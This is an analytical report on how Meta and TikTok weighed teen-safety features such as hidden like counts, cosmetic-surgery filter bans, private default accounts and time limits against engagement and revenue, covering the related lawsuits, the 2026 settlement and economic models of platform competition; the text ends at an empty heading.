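In 2019 Instagram worked on two changes meant to stop people from comparing themselves unfavorably with others. One would hide the number of likes on other people's posts, and the other would ban photo filters that mimic cosmetic surgery. Staff argued that both changes would benefit teenagers, but the company settled on milder versions that did less harm to its business. Instagram made hidden likes an optional setting in 2021. It lifted a temporary ban on many of the filters in 2020 but stopped recommending them.

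### What Project Daisy cost

Instagram staff called the plan to hide like counts Project Daisy. In the version they tested, users could see like counts on their own posts but not on anyone else's. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from two Harvard research centers, reconstructs the project from documents that Frances Haugen leaked. Many teenagers had told Instagram's researchers that likes made them anxious and that they deleted posts that got too few. Their anxiety was also a commercial problem, since 37% of teenagers cited fear of getting too few likes or comments as a reason for abandoning a post. Staff also hoped to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing" and to improve its "reputation and positioning".

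On November 8, 2019, Mosseri told a conference that Instagram would "make decisions that hurt the business if they're good for people's well-being". Six days later, Instagram began a six-week test that hid like counts from 12% of its monthly users worldwide. The table shows the main results, with margins of error in brackets.

| Measure | Teenagers | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | +0.02% (±0.16) | −0.09% (±0.07) |
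| Sessions | −0.34% (±0.40) | −0.28% (±0.21) |
| Time spent | −0.19% (±0.49) | −0.29% (±0.24) |
| Likes | −1.04% (±0.40) | −1.16% (±0.32) |
| Comments | −2.67% (±1.03) | −2.13% (±0.70) |
| Revenue | not given | −1.0% (±0.9) |

The revenue loss could have been from 0.1% to 1.9%. People saw about as many ads as before, so the loss seems to have come from fewer clicks. The loss of daily users was tiny, about one in 1,100, but statistically significant.

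Instagram might have recovered some of this if people who worried less about likes had posted more, but the test found no clear increase in posting. Posts to the main feed rose by 2.6%, with a margin of error of 5.2 points.

### What users gained

In a survey at the end of the test, younger users with hidden likes cared slightly less about how many likes they got (an average of 2.80, against 2.92 in the control group) and compared their likes with other people's less often (2.44 against 2.64). But they felt no better when they looked at their feeds (3.51 against 3.52), and their time on Instagram felt no more meaningful to them.

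The Harvard paper nonetheless credits Daisy with positive effects on teenagers' well-being. That conclusion relies on a question about whether Instagram *would* be better or worse if people could see only their own likes. Those who had tried this were slightly more favorable, which suggests they liked the idea but doesn't measure how they felt. A later internal study provides better evidence. It surveyed about 100,000 people in the spring of 2020 and found that Daisy reduced negative social comparison, the harm it was meant to address, by only 2%. The flat results on well-being don't rule out a real benefit for the teenagers who worried most.

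Some users also missed like counts, which had helped them decide what was worth their attention. One tester would scroll past a meme unless it had about 100,000 likes.

### From a launch plan to a setting

Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended launching hidden like counts, though they admitted that their findings did not strongly support a launch and called it "a judgment call". They cited "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics" as a reason to go ahead. They advised against hiding likes on Facebook, where a test in Australia had found that likes were "not a top concern for people". The plan was to launch on Instagram on March 3, 2020, with publicity designed to "ensure credit ladders up to the Facebook company".

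Daisy did not launch in March. A later document set out two options: launch it after more research and some adjustments, or block the launch because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. In May 2021 Instagram released it as a setting that users had to turn on, explaining that hidden likes were "beneficial for some, and annoying to others".

The states that sued Meta in 2023 called this explanation false. Their complaint, part of which HackerNoon reprinted as *Facebook and Instagram's Utilization of Dopamine-Driven Features to Foster User Engagement* (2023), accuses Meta of pretending that it lacked evidence of a benefit. In a separate complaint, Massachusetts (2023) describes the outcome as a veto. Meta's explanation fit its own survey results better than the states acknowledge. But it was incomplete, because the researchers had seen the same results and still leaned toward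 a launch, and Meta did not mention the revenue targets.

### What changes when hiding is optional

In Meta's internal figures from 2021, 0.72% of users had likes hidden when they had to opt in, and 35% did when hiding was the default. If hiding likes reduces revenue from each of those users by the same 1%, the optional version costs Instagram about 0.007% of its revenue, and hiding likes by default while letting users restore them would have cost 0.35%. These estimates are rough because people who choose a setting may differ from those who don't, but making Daisy optional removed nearly all of its cost.

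It removed most of the benefit too, partly because one person's setting affects other people, which isn't true of a tool such as Take a Break. Among other things, testers liked that nobody else could see their posts fail. One was pleased that if a post flopped, "I'll be the only one that will notice". In the 2021 version, users could still hide the counts on their own posts, but they had to turn on a second option to do it. Users who left it off gained almost nothing from other people's choices. If a teenager who left it off has 300 followers, and 0.72% of them hide likes on the posts they see, about two can't see how many likes the teenager's latest photograph got. If hiding were the default, about 105 couldn't.

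The argument for making hidden like counts optional is that the setting reaches the people who want it without annoying everyone else. That is reasonable for adults, who were less worried about likes to begin with, but weaker for teenagers. Instagram could have hidden likes by default for teenagers alone, as the states argued in their complaint. In the 2019 test, teenagers' daily use, sessions and time spent showed no statistically significant fall, although the margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest one. Meta will now have to hide likes by default for teenagers in the states that joined the August 2026 settlement, which gives the company six months to make the changes, according to PPC Land (2026).

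Instagram found that Daisy, its project to hide like counts, would reduce revenue by about 1%, and it declined to accept that loss. The refusal is less damning given that the company's own surveys could barely detect a benefit.

### The ban on cosmetic-surgery filters

No comparable experiment on the filters is public. Most of what is known comes from emails and memos that lawyers suing Meta chose to show in court or quote in complaints.

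Outside developers had made filters for Instagram that reshaped noses and jawlines in ways that makeup can't. In late 2019 the company temporarily banned them. Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president of product design, asked Mosseri and other executives to support a ban. She wrote that it was unrealistic to expect much academic research on something so new, but that the outside experts the company had consulted were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026) quotes her email from the trial transcript. The quotations are useful, although the group campaigns against Meta and its commentary is hostile.

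Instagram's head of policy was blunter, writing, "We're talking about actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia", according to Kindelan (2023). Body dysmorphia is a disorder in which people become preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Internal surveys gave some reason for concern. In an April 2020 survey of 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India, 37% of the girls said other people's Instagram posts often or very often made them feel worse about their appearance. But the question was about posts in general, so it can't show what the filters added.

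Zuckerberg stressed this lack of evidence, saying he had seen "no data" that the filters caused harm, and insisted that there was "demand" for them, according to a CNN report relayed by UNB. Both sides were right that evidence was lacking, but they disagreed about what to do without it. Stewart expected that proof might not come for many years, "if ever," and thought the risk to minors justified caution in the meantime.

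### Growth in Asia

The most influential objection seems to have been commercial. John Hegeman, a Meta executive, wrote that a blanket ban on effects that makeup can't achieve would "limit our ability to be competitive in Asian markets, including India". Mosseri replied that he agreed but would probably "frame things differently". The Tech Oversight Project thinks he wanted to disguise a commercial argument. Mosseri may also have thought Hegeman was making a fair point badly, since he added that the wording wasn't earning Hegeman credibility with Stewart and her colleagues.

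A memo then gave executives two options:

- Keep the temporary ban. This would address the well-being concerns and carry no risk with the press or regulators, but it would limit growth.
- Lift the ban and stop recommending the filters. This would have a lower impact on growth but leave "a notable well-being risk".

The policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban while they gathered more data on teenage girls. Nick Clegg, then vice president of global affairs, warned that if the company lifted it, "We would - rightly - be accused of putting growth over responsibility", according to Reuters' *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial*. Mosseri and Zuckerberg preferred to lift it.

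Zuckerberg was due to discuss the matter with staff on April 2, 2020. According to The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms*, which summarizes the allegations in a lawsuit, the meeting was canceled the day before, and that same day he rejected the ban by email and told staff to "relax" or "lift" the temporary one. The Tech Oversight Project says the ban lasted only about two months, which is hard to reconcile with these dates. Stewart replied to Zuckerberg that one of her two teenage daughters had been hospitalized twice, partly for body dysmorphia. She acknowledged that this might bias her, but she had hoped for "a moderately protective stance".

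Accounts differ on where Mosseri stood. The Harvard paper, citing CNN, lists him among the executives who backed the ban, but he sided with Zuckerberg in the emails shown in court. He may have changed his mind. Silicon Republic reports that, according to the lawsuit, the proposal had unanimous support until an executive mentioned that Zuckerberg doubted the filters did "real harm".

This is a rare case in which executives openly cited competition as a reason to reject a protection for users. But Hegeman's email is a prediction. It doesn't include an estimate of how many users Instagram would lose or name a rival that would gain them, and it isn't based on any test that has become public. With Daisy, executives knew roughly what they would lose. With the filter ban, they had measured neither the growth they were protecting nor the harm they doubted, but they required proof only of the harm.

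### Mosseri's defense

Mosseri testified about the decision in a Los Angeles court in February 2026. The plaintiff, a young woman who had joined Instagram at nine, said that beauty filters had contributed to her body dysmorphia, according to Fortune (2026). "I was trying to balance all the different considerations," Mosseri said. He still agreed with the final policy, under which Instagram allowed filters that altered faces but did not promote them, and banned those that overtly promoted cosmetic surgery.

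He also defended it as a matter of expression, saying that Instagram wanted to keep people safe but also to "censor as little as possible" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*). He added that making money at the expense of people's well-being was bad for the company in the long run.

The argument about expression has some merit, because people choose filters for pictures of themselves and a ban would have covered adults as well as teenagers. Removing the filters from recommendations was also a real restriction, like the one YouTube placed on borderline videos. But the memo listed slower growth, not limits on expression, as the drawback of keeping the ban. If expression had been the main concern, Instagram could have allowed the filters for adults and blocked them for teenagers, whom Stewart most wanted to protect.

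The jury later found Meta and Google liable (Lecher, 2026, *Meta to pay $17 billion — and limit 'likes' for teens*). The jury was deciding whether the companies had been negligent in designing or running their platforms, so the verdict does not settle whether the filters caused harm.

By then the filters at issue were gone, because Meta had shut down all third-party augmented-reality filters, including harmless ones, in January 2025. Huamani and Ortutay report the closure without giving a reason, and such a broad shutdown is poor evidence that Meta had come to agree with Stewart.

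When Meta (2026) announced the August 2026 settlement, it referred to an "existing policy" of blocking teenagers from cosmetic-surgery filters and said it would now block extreme makeup filters for them too. It urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections as Instagram, since teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another". According to the Free Speech Center, however, Meta said that disabling the filters made sense whether or not competing platforms did the same.

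## Protections for teenagers: private accounts, time limits and safer feeds

In 2019, Instagram's researchers recommended making teenagers' accounts private by default. Meta expected to lose many young users as a result, and took five years to apply the setting to everyone under 16. Meanwhile, it released tools that teenagers had to find and switch on, and few did. Meta introduced the larger protections only after state governments had sued, and its August 2026 settlement with them requires stricter ones.

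### The private default that Meta shelved

Anyone can follow a public Instagram account and see its posts. The owner of a private account has to approve each follower, and only followers can see the posts. This keeps strangers away, but it also means fewer people see, like or comment on a teenager's posts, so Instagram has less reason to send the notifications that bring the teenager back. The effect is greatest for new users, who have no followers yet. A private default could therefore reduce the number of users as well as the time they spend on Instagram.

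Much of the evidence about Meta's decision comes from the school districts' 2025 brief. According to a summary of the brief in *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, an After Babel newsletter article hostile to the company, researchers proposed the private default in 2019, partly to protect teenagers from unwanted sexual messages. Executives then asked the growth team, which works on attracting and keeping users, how it would affect usage. The team replied that it would "likely smash engagement, DAP, MAP, etc." (the abbreviations refer to daily and monthly users), and Meta put the idea off.

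By 2020 staff had a more detailed plan, called Smart Defaults. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all favored making teenagers' accounts private, according to Legal Reader. But the growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year, and the plaintiffs say that executives shelved the plan. Another internal analysis forecast that time spent would be 1.9% lower after five years.

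If Instagram had about as many teenage users in 2020 as it did in 2022 or early 2023, the 1.5 million it expected to lose in a year were at most 1.5% of them. By comparison, hiding like counts had reduced Instagram's daily users by 0.09%. The 1.5% is a rough estimate based on testimony about Take a Break, Instagram's reminder to pause. Volichenko, the former Instagram data scientist, measured its use in 2022 or early 2023 and found that about two in every thousand teenage users had taken it up. He agreed in court that this still came to hundreds of thousands of people, The Next Web reported, so Instagram must have had at least 100 million teenage users at the time.

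Teenagers also mattered more to Meta than their numbers alone would suggest. A 2016 email, one of the court exhibits listed by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), said that Zuckerberg had made teens the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. An internal document from 2024 still called new teenage users "mission critical to the success of Instagram", according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025).

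The plaintiffs say Meta also knew that a private default would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. That is about 2 billion a year, or roughly 1,300 for every monthly user the growth team expected to lose. Many of these interactions may have been no worse than spam, but some were serious. *Instagram head confronted at N.M. trial* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) describes internal emails that included a count of 500,000 victims of "inappropriate interactions with children" per day in 2020.

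Meta's general reply to the brief is that it cherry-picks quotations. The forecasts call for some caution, because a growth team has reason to stress a loss of users and the plaintiffs had reason to quote the most striking estimate. One argument against the default was that private accounts make it harder for some teenagers to find an audience on Instagram for their music or sport. But those teenagers could have switched back to a public account, so their needs justified letting teenagers change the setting rather than leaving everyone public.

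### Half the change in 2021

The Atlantic also published an account of Meta's internal documents on child safety. According to Briefly's summary, *Meta says it cares about kids*, Meta introduced restrictive safety features only gradually while its own staff described the risks.

In 2021 Instagram stopped adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them, and it made accounts private by default for new users under 16. Existing users with public accounts kept them unless they changed the setting. Someone who joined at 13 in 2020 could therefore reach 16 without Instagram ever making the account private.

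After Babel argues that the new default made little difference, citing an internal survey from July 2021 in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week. The survey is good evidence that the problem was common, but it is a poor test of the new default, which probably didn't cover most respondents.

The plaintiffs' later figures are more relevant. Over three months in 2023, they say, Instagram's "Accounts You May Follow" feature recommended nearly 2 million minors to adults whom the company classed as groomers, and 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request. The 2021 changes had restricted messages from strangers, but on these figures Instagram was still recommending minors' accounts to them.

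### Teen Accounts and what they cost

On September 17, 2024, Instagram announced Teen Accounts. According to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024), accounts became private for existing users under 16 and new users under 18. Teenagers could receive messages only from people they followed or were already connected to. Instagram would tell them to leave after 60 minutes each day and would mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Anyone under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings.

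According to The Next Web, Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions. When Meta hid like counts by default, only 35% of users left them hidden. The gap doesn't show that teenagers like the new restrictions better, because they have to ask a parent before switching them off. The 97% figure also excludes anyone who avoided the restrictions by claiming to be an adult.

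Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, said in an interview for Platformer's *Instagram makes teen accounts private by default* that teenagers "might use Instagram less in the short term" because of Teen Accounts, but that the change would be best for them and their parents in the long run. Meta made the change by default for tens of millions of people. This is one of the clearer cases of a platform accepting less use for its users' welfare, although Gleit did not estimate the loss and Meta was under heavy legal pressure.

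Instagram lost teenage users around this time. YPulse's *Internal documents reveal Instagram is struggling to win back teens* (2025) summarizes a Washington Post report on Meta's internal figures. Daily teenage users in developed markets had fallen 3.9% since late 2023, and monthly teenage users had fallen 8.4% in a year.

These figures do not isolate the effect of Teen Accounts. The daily figure covers a period that began almost a year before the launch, and Instagram had been losing ground with teenagers for much longer. By 2021, most young teens said they preferred Snapchat and TikTok, according to surveys cited in Fortune's *Facebook and Instagram fret over losing teens to Snapchat and TikTok* (2021). YPulse reports that the internal documents also contain other explanations: Instagram's content ran a week or two behind TikTok's trends, teenagers still felt a "pressure to be perfect",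 and 60% added nobody on their first day.

The private default may have contributed to that last problem, because new users can't see what friends with private accounts post until those friends accept a request. The count of teenage users is also uncertain. Teenagers who enter an adult birthday to avoid the restrictions may drop out of the count while still using Instagram, and Meta's efforts to identify them could add them back.

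Meta could separate these effects by making two comparisons with its own data, but neither is public. It introduced Teen Accounts first in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, then in the European Union, and elsewhere from January 2025, so it could compare countries before and after each launch. It could also compare existing users just under 16, whose accounts became private, with those just over 16, who could stay public.

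Any measured loss would also depend on how well the protections work. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the 53 safety features in 2025 and judged 64% of them ineffective or no longer available, according to After Babel. They found that Instagram still encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, who could then message them. Meta said the study misrepresented how its tools work. Béjar is a committed critic who later testified for the states, but if the findings are even partly right, any loss from Teen Accounts so far is smaller than it would have been if the protections had worked as described.

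### Two rivals with private accounts

TikTok made accounts private by default for users aged 13 to 15 in January 2021, three years and eight months before Instagram did the same for all its users under 16. Pinterest went further in 2023, making accounts private for everyone under 16 with no option to go public.

Pinterest probably had less to lose than Instagram from making teenagers' profiles private. People use Pinterest mainly to look for ideas, and a teenager can still search for pictures of bedrooms or hairstyles when nobody can see their profile. On Instagram, much of the appeal is that other people respond to what a teenager posts. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has pointed to the company's growth among Generation Z as a sign that protecting young people needn't drive them away. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since Generation Z now includes people in their late twenties,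 whom the rule doesn't affect.

TikTok is the more awkward comparison for Meta. Instagram feared losing teenagers to TikTok more than to any other app, and TikTok made younger teenagers' accounts private by default within months of Meta shelving the idea. TikTok remained popular with them, though private accounts may matter less on an app where people mostly watch strangers' videos.

### Tools that almost nobody used

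While the private default was on hold, Instagram launched two optional tools: Take a Break in 2021 and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, in 2023. Internal documents shown to jurors gave adoption rates of 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

How much a tool changes the average user's behavior depends on two things:

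total effect = share of people who use it × effect on each of them

Take a Break suggests a ten-minute pause. If everyone who turned it on spent ten minutes less on Instagram every day, the average teenager would spend about 11 seconds less a day at 1.8% adoption. The adoption rates in the first two rows of the table come from the trial, and everything else in the table is an assumption.

| Version of the tool | Share affected | Effect on each | Average effect |
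|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, counting everyone who turned it on | 1.8% | 10 minutes a day | 11 seconds |
| Optional, counting those who also took the break | 0.165% | 10 minutes a day | 1 second |
| On by default | 50% | 2 minutes a day | 1 minute |

In the last row each user changes much less, because people who choose a tool usually want it to work, while those who get it by default may ignore it. The average effect is still more than five times that of the first row. An optional tool with 1.8% adoption would have to cut each user's time by 83 minutes a day to save the average teenager even a minute and a half.

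Low adoption also protected Instagram's engagement figures. Volichenko testified that leaders had refused to turn on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, as they had earlier refused to do with Take a Break. According to SBS, he said that turning these features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, told the same jury that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" for tools that weren't on by default.

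Béjar testified that Take a Break was "designed to fail", partly because teenagers could keep snoozing the reminder, but this overstates the evidence. Volichenko, who was at least as disappointed by the results, objected only that the goal for the tool had been too modest. Meta's lawyer fairly pointed out that some heavy users open the app many times a day for short visits and would never trigger the reminder. That is a reason to expect little from Take a Break even if it were on by default, yet Instagram promoted it as one of its main answers to worries about excessive use. Mosseri conceded on the stand that the company hadn't disclosed how few teenagers used the tool, and said that usage had since "significantly improved".

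### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023 TikTok announced a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, on by default. The limit is only a prompt, because teenagers can enter a passcode and keep watching. In 2024, NPR reported on a Kentucky lawsuit whose blacked-out passages were still readable. According to those passages, TikTok had found in tests that the prompt reduced teenagers' use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager had written, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok responded that the lawsuit took quotations and old documents out of context.

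A minute and a half is 1.4% of the time the average teenager spent on TikTok, almost five times the 0.29% that Instagram lost among all users in its test of hidden likes. TikTok therefore gave up a measurable amount of use for a benefit that most teenagers would never notice. Some teenagers may have benefited more, since the average would be the same if one in ten stopped 15 minutes earlier and the rest ignored the prompt, and 15 minutes could matter at 1 a.m.

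Other internal documents in the Kentucky case suggest that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether press coverage of it improved public trust. A prompt that attracts coverage can do well on that measure even if it leaves 99% of viewing time unchanged.

### The safer feed that TikTok withheld from some users

TikTok changed its ranking in 2021 to stop filling people's feeds with one kind of harmful video, such as clips about self-harm. It kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to test whether the safer feed made people come back less often. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users* describes the experiment, citing a Bloomberg report on a confidential TikTok document.

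TikTok ran this as a holdout experiment, withholding the safer feed from 10% of users to measure its long-run effect on engagement. Facebook learned from the same kind of experiment that sending fewer notifications eventually increased use. Such experiments can help users by showing managers that a protection reduces engagement less than they feared. TikTok also went further than Instagram did with private accounts, because it gave the other 90% the safer feed before it knew the long-run effect.

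However, TikTok included minors in the holdout, and it didn't exempt the most dangerous videos. According to the document, one of them was a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes, such as sadness, that its rules allowed, while almost 10% broke the rules. The review can't show whether the safer feed would have saved him. TikTok later told Congress that it did not believe its platform had caused users to take their own lives.

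The internal document recommended making future holdouts smaller and shorter, with less than 1% of users for seven days. Cutting the group to a tenth of its size makes the margin of error about three times wider, so if TikTok could measure a change in daily users to within 0.03% with 15 million people, it could still measure one to within about 0.1% with 1.5 million. The shorter length would have limited what TikTok learned much more, because effects on whether people return often take months to appear. A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team suggested a better fix to Bloomberg, which was to leave minors and content such as suicide videos out of the experiment. TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods, but it hasn't addressed his criticisms directly.

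The result of the experiment isn't public, so nobody outside TikTok can say whether the safer feed cost it any users.

### Two verdicts and a settlement

By early 2026, companies that had weighed protections mainly against lost engagement also had to consider the risk of losing jury trials. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of exposing children to sexual abuse material and letting adults solicit explicit images from them (Fortune, 2024). A jury found against Meta in March 2026. That month, a Los Angeles jury also held Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

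Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta or Google, but more than 3,000 claims were active in the federal litigation alone, and at $6 million each they would total over $18 billion. In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. One report put the possible penalties at up to $200 billion.

Meta settled in the second week of the trial. The Associated Press reported a payment of $17 billion and an agreement with 47 states, in PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta puts the payment at about $18 billion and says 52 attorneys general agreed, representing 48 states (all but Florida and New Mexico), the District of Columbia and three territories.

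Meta will pay the states about $12.7 billion over ten years. It will pay another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The guaranteed part averages $1.27 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's reported 2024 revenue of roughly $165 billion. Meta could easily lose more than that if the changes to its apps lead teenagers to use them less.

| Protection | Teen Accounts, 2024 | Settlement, 2026 |
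|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Reminder to leave after 60 minutes; parents could set a firm limit | Two-hour limit across Instagram and Facebook, which only a parent can lift |
| Night | Muted notifications, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.; parents could block access | No access to the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., by default |
| School day | No special rule | Most notifications muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. |
| Long sessions | Take a Break reminders, on by default | Prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use |
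| Feed | Teenagers can choose topics to see more of | Teenagers can choose a feed without personalized recommendations |
| Autoplay | No special rule | Teenagers can turn it off |

The new time limit is stronger than a reminder because it stops teenagers from scrolling, but it affects only those who would otherwise go past two hours. Private messaging doesn't count toward the limit. If, hypothetically, a fifth of teenagers spent three hours a day on the two apps and the rest spent less than two, the limit would cut daily use by an hour for each heavy user and by 12 minutes for the average teenager. That average cut would be eight times the effect of TikTok's prompt. The real effect will be smaller if teenagers use accounts that Meta fails to connect to them or persuade a parent to lift the limit.

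The two changes that most affect how the apps hold attention are both optional. Most teenagers will keep the personalized feed and autoplay unless they or their parents act, although Meta must periodically remind them that a feed without recommendations exists. Judging by Take a Break, few will switch. That feed is also a worse product for many people, so low uptake wouldn't necessarily mean that teenagers hadn't noticed it.

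### Research, lawsuits or laws

Meta's researchers had argued for private accounts five years before the company launched Teen Accounts, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain the delay. The timing fits a response to outside pressure much better.

| Change at Meta | What had happened or was about to happen |
|---|---|
| Private accounts for new users under 16, 2021 | TikTok made the change in January, and a British code on children's privacy was due to take effect in September |
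| Take a Break, December 7, 2021 | Haugen's documents had become public, and Mosseri was to testify before Congress the next day |
| Teen Accounts, September 2024 | 41 states and the District of Columbia had sued, and the Senate had passed a child-safety bill in July |
| Time limits and night blocks by default, August 2026 | Two juries had found against Meta, and a third was hearing evidence |

Timing alone is weaker evidence of political or legal pressure than it looks, because from 2021 onwards Meta nearly always had a hearing, a bill or a lawsuit ahead of it. Almost anything it launched would have come shortly before or after one. Platformer reported that Teen Accounts had been in development for many months, and Gleit said the company was listening to parents. Parents' worries were real and also made lawmakers and prosecutors act, so Meta could have been responding to both parents and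 officials.

Still, Meta's knowledge of the benefits had changed much less than the risk of doing nothing. By 2020 Meta had estimated how many contacts a private default would prevent and how many users the company would lose, and it decided against the change. By 2024 it faced lawsuits from most of the country. The expected loss of users may also have fallen, because TikTok had adopted its own private default and Instagram was already applying one to new users. In *Instagram’s Teen Safety Act*, Peers credited the launch to several years of state laws, lawsuits and a threatened act of Congress. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), by Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children's online safety, adds that Meta wanted to persuade lawmakers they didn't need to regulate it.

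American laws directly caused little of this. Courts had blocked most of the state laws on free-speech grounds, and the Senate's bill had stalled in the House. Meta was reacting to what lawmakers might do and to lawsuits already under way.

Legal pressure doesn't reliably produce protections that work, though. Volichenko testified that he was told his wellbeing team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits, Ortutay reports. Take a Break was useful for that purpose even if hardly anyone turned it on, because Meta could point to it. Jurors in Oakland also saw a document that said the company sometimes chose to "comply in the most minimal or literal way possible" with regulation. Fogu said he couldn't remember whether he had written the document.

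The settlement leaves less room for that, because it specifies hours and defaults, which an auditor will check every year for five years. The Center for Digital Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, said Meta agreed to these protections only because it might lose before a jury, after failing for ten years to introduce them by itself. That is a little unfair, since Meta introduced Teen Accounts without a court order. But until Meta was on trial, only parents could set a daily limit that teenagers couldn't dismiss. Meta has now agreed to apply one by default, though for only five years unless YouTube and TikTok join in.

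## What competition does to restraint

When Meta settled with the states in August 2026, it urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, because teenagers who are restricted on one app move to another. A service that does less to hold people's attention can lose their time to its rivals. But competition also lets users leave a service that treats them badly, so a service can lose out by harming users as well as by showing restraint. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how many users notice the harm and how much spare time they have.

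### When users can leave

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform and a weaker rival. Each platform earns more the longer its users stay, and each chooses what share of its feed to fill with harmful content, which keeps people on the platform longer but leaves them worse off. Some users are aware of the harm and take it into account when they choose a platform, while the rest are unaware of it.

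Without a rival, the dominant platform has two sensible options. It can show as much harmful content as possible and keep only the unaware users, or it can show just little enough for aware users to join too. If both groups are equally valuable to advertisers, maximum harm pays when

share of unaware users × minutes at maximum harm > minutes with restraint

In an invented example, users stay 60 minutes a day at maximum harm, except for aware users, who leave. All users stay 45 minutes at the highest level of harm that aware users will accept. If 20% of users are aware, maximum harm yields an average of 48 minutes across all users, so the platform chooses it. If 30% are aware, the average is only 42 minutes, so the platform limits harm to keep them. The platform's choice changes when the aware share passes 25%.

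When there is a rival that shows no harmful content, the dominant platform has to be at least as attractive as that rival to keep aware users. Suppose this lowers the time it can get from each user to 36 minutes. Restraint is then worthwhile for the platform only if at least 40% of users are aware. Without restraint, it would keep only the unaware users, and if they were 60% of all users and spent 60 minutes each, the average across all users would also be 36 minutes.

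| Share of users who are aware | Platform without a rival | Dominant platform with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Maximum harm | Maximum harm |
| 25% to 40% | Restraint, 45 minutes | Unstable, often maximum harm |
| Above 40% | Restraint, 45 minutes | Stronger restraint, 36 minutes |

These thresholds follow from the conditions in the paper if the dominant platform is so much better than its rival that unaware users stay with it whatever the rival shows. In the middle row, neither company has a stable best choice. If the dominant platform always chose maximum harm, its rival could show more harmful content without losing aware users, and the dominant platform could then win them back by showing slightly less. In the model, both companies therefore choose partly at random. With 30% of users aware, and if harmful content lengthens both platforms' sessions in the same proportion, the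 dominant platform would choose maximum harm about 93% of the time.

Competition therefore does nothing for users when few of them are aware, helps them when many are, and can hurt them in between. Banchio and colleagues prove that it does hurt them just above the lower threshold. Strengthening the rival can also hurt users, for the same reason. In one of their simulations, the dominant platform shows less harmful content as the rival improves, until it stops trying to keep every aware user. The expected amount of harmful content then jumps on both services.

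Nobody has measured where real markets fall in the table. The paper's numerical illustration puts the thresholds at about 8% and 14%, but those figures are invented, like 25% and 40%. An earlier version, *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025), cites evidence that up to 60% of users have problems with self-control. That figure doesn't give the share of aware users, because someone who can't stop scrolling at midnight may know that the app is bad for them and choose a calmer one for that reason.

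### When time is scarce

Most people use several platforms and divide their time among them, and Ichihashi and Kim (2022) build their model in *Addictive Platforms* on this behavior. In the model, users know how addictive each service is before they join. They find a more addictive service less worth joining, but spend more time on it once they have joined.

The effect of a rival then depends on how much time the user has. If time is so scarce that a single platform would get all of it, that platform gains nothing by being addictive. Two platforms have to divide the same hours, and each can take some from the other by becoming more addictive. If time is plentiful, a single platform makes itself as addictive as it can without losing the user, whereas a user with two platforms can drop the worse one. Solving Ichihashi and Kim's plotted example at two points gives these results, in arbitrary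 units.

| Time available | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce (0.5) | One | 0 | 0.14 |
| Scarce (0.5) | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Plentiful (1.2) | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| Plentiful (1.2) | Two | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The second platform makes the user about a fifth worse off when time is scarce, even though there is more to choose from. When time is plentiful, the user gets some benefit with the second platform and none without it.

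Ichihashi and Kim also find that rivals can become more addictive than is good for their own profits. If addictive features cost money to build, each company pays for features that mostly cancel out its rivals'. A common cap on addictiveness would then raise every platform's profit. They suggest companies could agree on measures like letting users hide likes or stop infinite scrolling. So a company that asks for its rivals to face the same limits may sincerely care about users and also stand to profit.

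Users can't easily fix this by limiting their own time. One person's limit doesn't change how a company designs its product, so in the model nobody gains by setting one alone, although everyone might gain if all users did. A legal limit on total screen time can reduce addictiveness, but companies still compete for the hours it allows. A separate limit for each platform, set at the time people would spend there if nothing were addictive, would also remove the incentive to compete for those hours.

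### Who pays

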